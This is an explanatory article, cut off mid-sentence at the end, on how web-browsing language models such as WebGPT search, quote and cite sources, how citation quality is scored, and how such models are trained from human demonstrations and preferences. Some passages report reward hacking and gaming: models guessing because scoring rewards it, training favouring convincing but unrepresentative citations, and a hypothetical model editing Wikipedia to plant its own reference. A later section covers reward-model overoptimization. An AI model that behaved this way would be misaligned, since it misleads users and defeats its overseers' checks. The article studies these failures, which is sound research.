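# How web-browsing language models search, quote and cite, and where their grounding fails

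## Why language models are given a browser and asked to cite

A web-browsing language model is connected to a search engine. Given a question, it runs searches, opens some of the results, and writes an answer that links its statements to those pages. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early one, built at OpenAI. The design is now common. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent models are made to use a search tool, and *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) refers to citations that "millions of users encounter daily".

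A language model can answer a question without a browser or citations. It is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues, and it continues a question with an answer. Developers add a browser to address weaknesses in these unaided answers.

### Answering from memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

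A model can get a person's birthday only from text that mentions it, because birthdays can't be worked out from general principles. Einstein's appears many times in training text, but a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on error for arbitrary facts like these. The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data. After the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text, it will produce falsehoods at least as often as the singleton rate, minus some corrections. These are small when the training set is large, each question has many possible wrong answers, and the model's probabilities match real frequencies. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get birthdays wrong at least 20% of the time. The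 reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of things not yet seen.

A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to. This mostly fails, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how models are scored. Most of the standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune a model for high scores also tune it to guess.

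A model's memory can also be out of date, because some facts change after training ends. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such changes: footballers who had moved club, company officers who had left, and drug labels with new clauses. They gave models statements containing either the old or the new value and asked whether each was accurate. From memory, the models were right in 46 to 58% of the cases where they gave a verdict, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Search raised those figures by 27 to 42 percentage points. Memory did worse on open questions about the same facts, where a model couldn't just guess yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 correctly without search. Memory is almost useless when the facts are obscure as well as new. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 335 hard questions that each depend on something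 published in the preceding 90 days, every model tested scored below 2% without tools.

Retrieval helps by adding the fact to the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. If a sentence in the context names the current chief executive, the model can copy or paraphrase it, even if it never appeared in the training data. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, when a search turns up nothing, the same marking scheme still rewards a guess.

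### Fetching once, and browsing

The simpler way to get text into the context is fixed retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program ranks a store of passages by how well they match the user's question and pastes the best few into the context before the model writes. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, for example, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and gave the model the top five, with an instruction to cite them. On one of their question sets, those five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers wanted. The model could not search for the rest because retrieval had ended before it started writing.

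Some questions can't be answered with a single search. One question in Cheng and colleagues' search test asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted "orphan" status to a drug it identifies only by a database number. A model has to look up the number to find the drug's name, then search again using that name. The 15 models on that test averaged about three to five searches per question.

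Hence the agent: a language model run in a loop, in which it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the difference from fixed retrieval as control over when, what and how to retrieve. A program around the model, the harness, does the mechanical work. It shows the model the question and the list of permitted commands, waits for a command, runs it, and adds the outcome to the context. For the drug question, a plausible run goes like this:

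1. The context holds the question. The model issues a search for the database number.
2. The harness runs the search and adds the results, one of which gives the drug's name.
3. The model issues a second search, for that name together with the agency and "orphan designation".
4. The harness adds the new results. The model asks to open the agency's page, and the harness adds its text.
5. The model issues the command that ends the search, and answers "October".

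Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the standard notation, which fits on a line:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the text the harness returns at step $t$ (an "observation"), $a_t$ is the command the model issues in response (an "action"), and $c_t$ is the context, which is everything so far in order. The model is $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next command given the context. In ReAct the model may also write a "thought", a line of reasoning that is added to the context and has no effect outside it. The commands, what each returns, and the instructions for using them together make up the agent's interface. ReAct's interface had three commands, which let the model search for a Wikipedia entry and get its first five sentences, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer.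 WebGPT had a longer list, which included a command for quoting a passage. At each step, WebGPT gave the model a new summary of the current state and kept nothing else from earlier steps, whereas the formula uses the full context.

Letting a model browse isn't always better than giving it passages up front. When Gao and colleagues let a 2023 ChatGPT model search while writing its answer, it produced 32% of the expected short answers, against 40% when it was given five passages at the start. The model had been prompted but not trained to search, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. But a more recent comparison, *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), found that neither method was consistently better and that the agent cost up to 3.6 times as much.

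Letting the model control its searches also means it can skip one it needs. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum would be open, and the model looked it up and correctly reported that it was closed until October 2027. When asked for a five-day Normandy itinerary, the same model included an afternoon at the museum without checking whether it was open. To measure this, they paired direct questions about whether a public figure was still alive with requests for which that person would have been an obvious recommendation, such as a request for someone to write a foreword. They kept only requests for which the model, with search off, recommended the dead person every time. With search on and the models set to high effort, accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower on the indirect requests than on the direct questions. A fixed-retrieval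 system would have retrieved something for every request, but with the request itself as the query, the results might not have mentioned the death.

### What the citations are for

A model could browse, read, and reply without citing anything. One reason to ask for citations is that a reader who doubts a statement can open the cited page and check it, which isn't possible when a model answers from memory.

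The other reason is that citations make the model easier to train. OpenAI wanted to improve WebGPT by having people compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one, with factual accuracy among the criteria. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and hours of research, and careful raters may still disagree. When an answer quotes its sources, raters can instead check whether the quoted passage supports the sentence, which takes a minute and little beyond careful reading. Nakano and colleagues note that this check is also much easier to write down as an unambiguous procedure. Raters therefore agree more often, and the model learns more from each comparison. They made references compulsory largely for this reason.

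Nakano and colleagues saw a problem with each of these reasons at the time. When raters reward convincing references, training favors such references whether or not they fairly represent the evidence. Citations also make an answer look authoritative, which invites readers to rely on it without opening the sources. Phukan and colleagues report that users often do this. The benefit to readers therefore depends a good deal on the citations being sound even when nobody checks them.

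### A working link, a supported claim, a true claim

"Sound" can mean three different things, and discussions of AI citations run them together all the time.

Onweller and colleagues test whether each cited link exists by having a program fetch it. A link passes if it returns a page with readable content, and fails if it returns a "404 not found" error, times out or blocks the program. A failure doesn't prove that the model invented the address, because the site may have taken the page down since.

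A citation can lead to a real page on the right subject that still does not support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) includes an example answer which states that the James Webb Space Telescope "has captured the first direct image of an exoplanet". The cited NASA page is about researchers using Webb to confirm that a planet exists, which is different from photographing one. The paper's test for support is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement if "according to the cited webpages" were put in front of it.

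A claim can agree with its cited source and still be false. Walters and colleagues report that on 8 August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, with a link to an article on PayPal's own site. The link was real, but the article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

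The properties come apart in the other direction too. A true statement may carry a dead link, or a link to a page about something else, or no link. Published scores don't always make clear which property they measure. Onweller and colleagues, for instance, have a score named "Fact Check", which compares each claim with the page cited for it and takes the page's word. It is a measure of support. (For the leading models in their study, over 94% of links worked, while the support score ran from 39 to 77%.)

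### Citation recall and citation precision

Most of the measurements of support use two quantities that Liu and colleagues defined. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an answer makes four claims that need a source.

| Claim | Pages cited | Cited pages that support it | Fully supported? |
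|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | yes |
| C | 1 | 0 | no |
| D | 0 | 0 | no |

Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the answer's four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. Claim D has no citation, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. Liu and colleagues also combine the two figures by taking their harmonic mean, which here is 0.6.

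Either number is easy to inflate by itself. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. One that made twenty claims and gave a single good citation for one of them would have perfect precision but a recall of 5%. Neither number measures whether a claim is true, so the PayPal answer, taken as one claim with one citation, scores 100% on both.

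Two of Liu and colleagues' scoring rules matter when reading published figures. First, they count nearly everything as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempt little more than the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. Second, a page that supports only part of a sentence can count towards precision. For example, the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels" might cite one page that covers the heart and another that covers cholesterol. Both count because together they support the whole sentence. If a third cited page supported the whole sentence alone, the first two would no longer count.

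Liu and colleagues paid people to make these judgements. Gao and colleagues automated them with a model judge, a language model used to decide whether a source supports a claim. Write $\phi(p, s) = 1$ if the judge finds that text $p$ supports statement $s$, and 0 if not. A statement counts towards recall when $\phi = 1$ for all its cited passages joined together. A citation $c$ from the set $C$ attached to that statement then counts towards precision unless it is irrelevant, meaning that it fails by itself and the others manage without it:

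$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

If the statement as a whole lacks support, none of its citations count. On the four claims above, this rule gives the same 2/4 and 3/4, as long as the judge reads the pages correctly.

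## The WebGPT browser, command by command

WebGPT's browser is text-based. The model gets a written description of the current page and replies with a one-line command. The model is a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, further trained to use these commands.

Before WebGPT, OpenAI had tried to build an agent that operated a browser from the pixels on the screen, in a project called World of Bits. John Schulman, one of WebGPT's four project leads, said on the podcast TalkRL that the project came "way too early" and that the company abandoned it for a few years. The idea became practical again because later language models were good at handling text, and a program can extract most of a page's information as text.

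### The commands

Nakano and colleagues gave the model these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Search <query>` | Runs the query on the search engine Bing and shows the results |
| `Clicked on link <number>` | Opens the page that the link leads to |
| `Find in page: <text>` | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| `Quote: <text>` | Saves the text as a reference, if it is on the page |
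| `Scrolled down <1, 2, 3>` | Moves down by one, two or three steps |
| `Scrolled up <1, 2, 3>` | Moves up in the same way |
| `Top` | Returns to the start of the page |
| `Back` | Returns to the previous page |
| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| `End: <Nonsense, Controversial>` | Stops browsing and gives no answer |

Any other output is an invalid command. The harness ignores it but still counts it towards the maximum number of commands, which was 100 when Nakano and colleagues evaluated the system.

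Browsing also ends without an `End` command when the model has used up its commands or its quotes have reached a maximum total length. The model then writes an answer, as long as it has saved at least one quote.

None of these commands can fill in a form, so the model can interact with the web only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. If it could edit pages, checking that a quote appears on a page would be worthless, because the model could have put it there. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it.

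### Turning a page into text

When the model clicks a link, a script fetches the page's HTML and simplifies it with Mozilla's Readability tool. The harness then converts the result into plain text.

- It replaces each link with a number, the link's text and the domain it leads to, all inside an unusual kind of bracket. The number is the link's position on the page, and the model uses it to click. If the link leads to the same site, the harness omits the domain.
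- It replaces each image with its "alt text", a short description that the page's author may have supplied. If there isn't one, the model gets only the word "Image".
- It marks superscripts and subscripts with ^ and _, so that 10⁶ becomes 10^6 and not 106.
- It extracts the text of PDFs with a separate tool and passes plain text files through unchanged. For other file types, and for pages that fail to load in time, it shows an error message.

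Some pages contain the unusual brackets in their own text. The harness replaces these with similar characters, so the brackets always mark a link in the text the model receives.

This conversion loses some information. Schulman gave the example of sites that depend heavily on images or on JavaScript, which makes pages interactive. If a number appears only in a chart and the alt text doesn't mention it, the model never receives it, so it can't quote it.

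The harness also removes every search result and link that leads to Reddit or Quora, a question-and-answer site, so that the model can't copy an answer from either. Most of the questions used to train and test WebGPT came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and many of them already have answers there.

Other sites may have reposted discussions from the two blocked sites, so the harness also compares each page with the question and, if there is one, the reference answer. If the page shares a run of ten words (a "10-gram") with either, the model gets an error message instead of the page. The question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" has 13 words and so contains four such runs, while "What does a wedding look like?" is too short to contain any. The rule would also block an independent article that happened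 to use the same wording. It is meant to keep the model from copying existing answers during training and testing, though an ordinary user might find the Reddit thread useful.

### Quoting

To quote a passage, the model writes `Quote:` followed by the passage's text. The harness searches the current page for that text. If it finds a match, it saves the extract with the page's title and domain.

A quote doesn't have to match the page text exactly. The harness first removes the link numbers and brackets from the page text, so the model can leave them out of its quote. It also ignores capitalization and whitespace, including line breaks. But if the model changes a word or a digit, the match fails and the harness saves nothing. `Find in page` uses the same matching rules, except that whitespace counts.

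A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so copying out a long passage is slow. The model can instead write just the start and end of the passage, with a dash between them. The harness finds both on the page and fills in the text between them, so a dozen words can be enough to quote a whole paragraph.

In *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) built a public Chinese-language version of the WebGPT browser, and their model always quotes in this way. If the first or last words of a passage occur more than once, several passages can match. Their program takes the longest, and they note that requiring more words at each end makes the problem rarer. Their browser also restricts a quote to the window on display, which holds at most 500 Chinese characters, whereas WebGPT's harness searches the page's text. They therefore added a `Merge` command, which joins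 the last two quotes into one, for passages that run from one window into the next. It made up 5.4% of the commands people issued.

With either way of quoting, the saved words really were on the page when the harness fetched it. The model can't invent a source either. It never has to type a web address, and the harness takes the title and domain from the page itself. So the question of whether a cited source exists is more or less settled before the model starts its answer. (The words are those of the converted text, so a "quote" could include an image's alt text, which most readers of the page would never see.)

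### A fresh context at every step

At each step, WebGPT gets a new summary containing the question, the quotes saved so far, its past commands, the current page's title, the text at the scroll position, and the number of commands left.

Because nothing else carries over, quoting is also the only way for the model to keep what it has read. If it moves on without quoting a useful paragraph, it loses that paragraph unless it returns to the page. The model has no command for making notes, so it can't record that a page looked out of date or that two pages disagreed.

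Qin and colleagues say the summary keeps so little because the full history might not fit into the model's input. Their own version keeps the current window and the one before it. To test which parts of the summary matter, they removed one part at a time and trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the rest. With the full summary, the model chose the same command as the human at 58.9% of steps. This fell to 53.4% without the list of past commands, and to 55.5% without the saved quotes. Without the previous window it fell only to 57.7%, so WebGPT probably lost little by leaving that out.

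The quotes mattered more when the model was choosing what to quote next. Qin and colleagues scored each passage the model chose by its overlap with the passage the human had chosen, and removing the earlier quotes lowered the average score from 59.8 to 54.7. This makes sense, because what is still missing depends on what has already been saved. Both tests measure how well a fairly small model imitates people, though, not the quality of the final answers.

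### An illustration: one question in nine commands

The run below uses the question about training crows. The first four commands, and the summary that follows them, are adapted from an example in Nakano and colleagues' paper. Everything from the fifth command onwards, including the second web page, is invented.

1. `Search how to train crows to bring you gifts`. The harness shows a page of Bing results.
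2. `Clicked on link 1`. This opens "Gifts From Crows", a page on the site Outside My Window.
3. `Quote:`, followed by a sentence about crows and their relatives, the corvids. The harness finds the sentence on the page and saves it.
4. `Back`. The harness returns to the search results.

At this point the model's entire context is as follows, with the longer texts shortened:

| Part of the summary | Content |
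|---|---|
| Question | How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts? |
| Saved quotes | One, from "Gifts From Crows": "... corvids are the only ones known to give gifts to humans" |
| Past commands | The search, the click, the quote and the step back |
| Title | The words "Search results for", then the query |
| Scroll position | 0 to 11 |
| Text | Link 0, a PetHelpful page on making friends with crows, with a few lines about moving house; link 1, "Gifts From Crows", with a few lines on telling a gift from dropped food |
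| Commands left | 96 |

The rest of "Gifts From Crows" is no longer in the context. The model has a quote about crows giving gifts, but nothing on how to get them to do it, so it searches again.

5. `Search what to feed wild crows`. The harness shows new results.
6. `Clicked on link 0`. This opens an invented page called "Feeding Crows".
7. `Find in page: peanuts`. The harness jumps to the first mention, which saves some scrolling.
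8. `Quote: Crows fed peanuts—within two weeks.` This is the shorthand. The harness finds both ends and saves the full sentence, "Crows fed peanuts every morning usually start waiting for them within two weeks."
9. `End: Answer`. Browsing stops.

The harness now writes one last context, which is much shorter:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | The question about crows, as before |
| Quote 1 | "Gifts From Crows", its domain, and the saved sentence about corvids |
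| Quote 2 | "Feeding Crows", its domain, and the saved sentence about peanuts |

The searches, the list of commands and the pages themselves have all gone. From the question and the two quotes, the model has to write an answer that cites the quotes by number. Suppose it writes these three sentences:

| Sentence in the answer | Quote cited | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Crows are among the few animals known to give gifts to people. | 1 | Yes |
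| If you feed them peanuts every morning, they should start bringing gifts within two weeks. | 2 | No, because the quote is about crows waiting for food |
| Crows remember faces, so the same person should always feed them. | None | No source |

The second sentence combines the two quotes into a claim found in neither. The third comes from the model's memory and may well be true, but nothing the model saved is relevant to it. Citation recall is 1/3 and citation precision is 1/2, even though both quotes match their pages word for word.

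### What the quotes don't guarantee

The harness checks every quote against its page, but no program checks the answer against the quotes. In Nakano and colleagues' experience, WebGPT's false statements typically came from paraphrasing or combining information badly and were seldom wild inventions. (Some of its errors had a different cause. OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT admits that the models sometimes quoted unreliable sources, and in that case a faithful paraphrase is false as well.)

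Nakano and colleagues print the model's answer to a randomly chosen question, why people decided that certain words were "bad", along with every quote the model saved. It saved five quotes from three sites, but the answer cites only two, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. Those two support most of the answer's claims. The opening sentence, about what "we have all been taught", has no citation.

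The meaning also changes slightly. According to the radio page, it is "hard to give a single answer" to why some words are bad, but in the model's version there is no single answer. The difference hardly matters here, but matching quotes against pages can't catch it, and a similar change in a sentence about a drug dose could be serious.

The missing citation may be acceptable by Nakano and colleagues' standard. They told the people comparing answers to treat a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Liu and colleagues make no exception for common knowledge, so the same answer would score lower on citation recall.

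A further weakness comes from separating browsing from answering. When the model writes the answer, it can't go back to the text around a quote. For example, a page might describe a popular theory and explain in the next paragraph that experiments have refuted it. If the model quotes only the first paragraph, the quote is genuine and the match succeeds, but the final context omits the refutation, even if the model read it while browsing. Qin and colleagues told the people who used their browser not to take sentences out of context because doing so can alter their meaning. The harness can also shorten the final context, which Nakano and colleagues say includes the question and the quotes "with some truncation".

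In exchange, the design makes the answers easier to inspect. The final context contains only the question and the quotes, so it is short enough for a person to read in full. If a claim in the answer isn't in the quotes, it must have come from the question or the model's memory. If an agent keeps every page in its context, the claim could have come from any of those pages.

### Nearly the same browser for people

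GPT-3 couldn't use this browser without further training because it hadn't learned the format of valid commands. Schulman gave a broader reason for doubt, which is that the web has plenty of finished writing, such as essays and conversations, but little that shows someone carrying out a task in many steps. OpenAI therefore paid people to answer questions in the browser and recorded their commands for the model to imitate.

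Imitation works best when the person and the model have the same information and the same choices. Someone using an ordinary browser might get the answer from a chart or compare six open tabs. A model with WebGPT's commands could do neither, so it would learn little from a recording of someone doing so. Nakano and colleagues therefore built a graphical version of the text browser for people, which was easier to use but showed essentially the same information.

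The graphical browser for people matches the model's version, with two exceptions. The model gets a list of its past commands, which the graphical version omits because people can remember theirs. The model can also scroll two or three steps at once, which uses fewer commands. People are used to scrolling one step at a time, so their version offers only single steps, and the harness merges repeated ones afterwards. For example, three presses of "down" become one `Scrolled down 3` in the recording.

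Qin and colleagues object to this merging. A person who scrolls down three times has usually looked at each window in turn and found nothing useful. The merged recording contains the jump but not the windows in between, so the model has to learn to jump three steps without seeing what made the person keep scrolling.

In one of the WebGPT recordings, a person answering a question about crop circles opened the first search result, went back and opened the third, then scrolled down four times and up three times before quoting anything. Merging could reduce those seven scrolls to three commands, and the model would never see some of the windows the person had checked.

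Qin and colleagues kept every scroll as a separate step. Their objection is plausible, but they offer no measurement to support it. People using their browser issued an average of 22.9 commands per question, for only 2.5 searches and 3.3 opened pages, and scrolling down was among the most frequent commands. Each extra command that comes from keeping every scroll requires another run of the model on a new context and brings it closer to the limit.

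They also removed `Find in page`, which people seldom used in trials, because they doubted that a model could learn the command from so few examples.

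## What WebGPT learned from human demonstrations and preferences

Nakano and colleagues call the recorded browsing sessions demonstrations. They also collected comparisons, in which a person read two answers to the same question, with their quotes, and chose the better one. The 6,209 demonstrations took about 15 minutes each and the 21,548 comparisons about ten, or roughly 1,550 hours of browsing and 3,600 hours of comparing. Fifty-six contractors did the work, and the five most active provided about half of it. Over 90% of the questions came from ELI5.

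OpenAI used the demonstrations to train GPT-3 to browse and the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. It then used those scores to train the browsing model further and to pick the best of many answers the model had written. The evaluation results below date from 2021 and current models are far stronger, so the problems with the training signal are more relevant today than the results themselves.

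### Copying the demonstrations

Training on demonstrations is plain imitation, or "behavior cloning". Each recorded step pairs a context $c_t$ with the command $a_t$ that the person issued in it. (The final answer counts as a command too.) Training makes the person's commands more probable by reducing the sum

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the model. A command to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.1 adds 2.3.

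Imitation alone made the browser useful. Nakano and colleagues tested the imitation model on TriviaQA, a collection of questions from trivia websites. TriviaQA answers are a word or two long, but WebGPT writes paragraphs, so they trained a copy of GPT-3 on 256 examples to extract the short answer from WebGPT's text. This copy answered 69.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for a copy trained the same way without WebGPT's text. The gap was wider on questions that didn't overlap with TriviaQA's training set, where the scores were 52.4% and 39.0%.

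Imitation training measures only whether the model does what the demonstrator did. It gives a careless demonstration as much weight as a careful one, and the model gets no credit for an answer better than the person's. Nakano and colleagues noticed that the reward model's scores usually kept rising after the model had started to get worse at predicting people's commands, so they used those scores to decide when to stop the imitation training.

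### What the raters judged

The people comparing answers read the first answer with its quotes, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for how well it was supported and whether it was relevant. They did the same for the second answer. Then they compared the two on several points, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and gave an overall preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

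Raters did no research of their own, and they could accept common knowledge without a quote. The most important consideration in their overall choice was whether an answer contained unsupported information, followed by whether it addressed the core question, then any further helpful information, then coherence and citation errors.

Training used only that overall choice, and even merged "much better" with "better". If a rater had marked the one sentence in an answer that lacked support, the reward model learned only that the answer had lost. Nakano and colleagues tried training it to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this didn't make it significantly more accurate. (For most of the project the intermediate steps were optional nine times out of ten anyway.)

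The choices were also noisy. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. OpenAI's researchers agreed with the raters 74% of the time.

### Turning choices into scores

The reward model starts as a copy of the imitation model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its input is a question and one answer with its quotes. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a rater prefers the first:

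$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|
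| 0 | 50% |
| 0.13 | 53% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The scores come from training on the raters' choices. The method is that of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with an allowance for ties. For each comparison, training reduces

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)\,\big]$$

with $p = 1$ if the rater chose A, $p = 0$ if the rater chose B, and $p = 1/2$ for a tie. If the rater's choice is a point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is a point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores the other way. A tie pulls them together. Nakano and colleagues trained on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

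In WebGPT, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the browsing model's average score by about 0.13, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons against the model trained on half as much data. Doubling the number of parameters raised the score by 0.09, for a win rate of about 52%. Both gains are small, and doubling the demonstrations takes a lot of human browsing. Doubling the number of comparisons used to train the reward model made it about 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

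### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted so that the outputs that led to high rewards become more probable. A WebGPT attempt is a whole run of browsing that ends in an answer. Its reward is the answer's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model:

$$R = r(q, a) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(y_t)}$$

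Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer with its quotes, and $y_t$ is each token the model produced during the run. $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ and $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ are the probabilities of that token in its context under the model in training and the imitation model. Nakano and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a token that is twice as probable under the model in training as under the imitation model lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014 points.

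The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. A model that drifts far enough can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty stops the model from settling on a single way of responding.

The average of that sum over many runs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model, in units called nats. Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model (175 billion parameters) at about 12 nats per run, when the penalty reduced its reward by only about a quarter of a point.

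After every run, the model also wrote 15 more answers from the same quotes, each with its own reward. Differences in answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than differences in browsing did, and answering took far fewer steps. The extra answers roughly halved the number of runs needed for training.

### Choosing the best of *n* answers

The alternative to further training was best-of-*n* selection, also known as rejection sampling. The imitation model answers the same question $n$ times, with separate browsing each time, and the user gets the answer with the highest score:

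$$a^* = \underset{a \in \{a_1, \ldots, a_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(q, a)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no extra training but uses a lot of compute at inference time. With $n = 64$ and a limit of 100 commands per run, one question can take 6,400 commands.

Selecting by score creates a measurement problem. The highest-scoring answer is partly the best one and partly the one whose score is most inflated, so its own score overstates its quality. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model on different comparisons and used it to score the winners. To avoid generating a fresh batch of answers for every value of $n$, they sampled $N$ answers once, ranked them from worst to best by the first reward model, and computed

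$$w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_N v_N, \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

where $v_i$ is the second model's score for the answer in place $i$. The weight $w_i$ is the share of all possible groups of $n$ in which that answer would win. With four answers and $n = 2$, for example, there are six pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The estimate predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. They expected it to become too optimistic at some larger $n$, when the winners would start to exploit flaws that the two reward models share.

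### How the answers compared with people's

The best system combined the largest model with best-of-64 selection. On questions held out from training, raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. The raters followed the same detailed procedure as in the training comparisons, and the model and demonstrators had both used the same browser and attached quotes to their answers. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model and demonstrators were about equally accurate, so raters probably preferred the model's answers for other qualities.

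Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted ELI5 answers on Reddit 69% of the time, a larger margin than in the previous comparison. Reddit answers seldom have citations, so Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and quotes from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new raters, who hadn't seen the detailed instructions, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim they weren't sure of.

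Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% preference for WebGPT's answers over human demonstrators' than on the comparison with Reddit answers. Raters find it hard to judge accuracy without quotes, and WebGPT's style differs enough from Reddit's that they could probably tell the two apart. Many ELI5 questions also get only a few low-effort replies. People go to ELI5 for an original, simple explanation, which the rating criteria didn't cover.

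TruthfulQA was a harder test. Its short questions invite a false answer based on a common misconception, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when prompted to be helpful, whereas WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. (To fit the format, Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of them blank, and blanks counted as true but uninformative.)

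On TruthfulQA, WebGPT gave truthful answers, and answers that were both truthful and informative, more often than GPT-3 but less often than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Some of its failures came from quoting unreliable sources, perhaps because training on rated ELI5 answers had given it little practice in avoiding them.

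### Why selection beat reinforcement learning

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the plain imitation model 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. By the inverse sigmoid, these rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points in reward-model score. If each doubling of the demonstrations kept adding 0.13 points, it would take nearly six doublings to gain 0.75 points.

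The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for imitation alone. Best-of-64 was 0.75 points ahead of the imitation model and 0.24 ahead of the demonstrators, so the imitation model would have been about half a point behind the demonstrators and won about 37% of comparisons with them. On that estimate, WebGPT outperformed the demonstrators because it also learned from human preferences.

Both methods used the same reward model, so why did selection gain more? Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

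- Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at each question, and more computation may simply help.
- The web is unpredictable. A single run may open poor pages, whereas selection can compare what 64 runs found. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also suggests that visiting many more websites was part of the advantage.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation models, with or without selection. Its scores may be less reliable for the different answers that reinforcement learning produces.
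- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and selection has almost none.

If the first two explanations are right, the comparison between 58% and 68% is unequal, because the selecting system did 64 times as much browsing per question. Nakano and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat when less computation was available for each answer, but combining the methods gained little over selection alone. They suggest this is because both methods exploit the same reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes answers less varied, leaving selection less to choose from.

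The third reason has since had some support from experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on climbing. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

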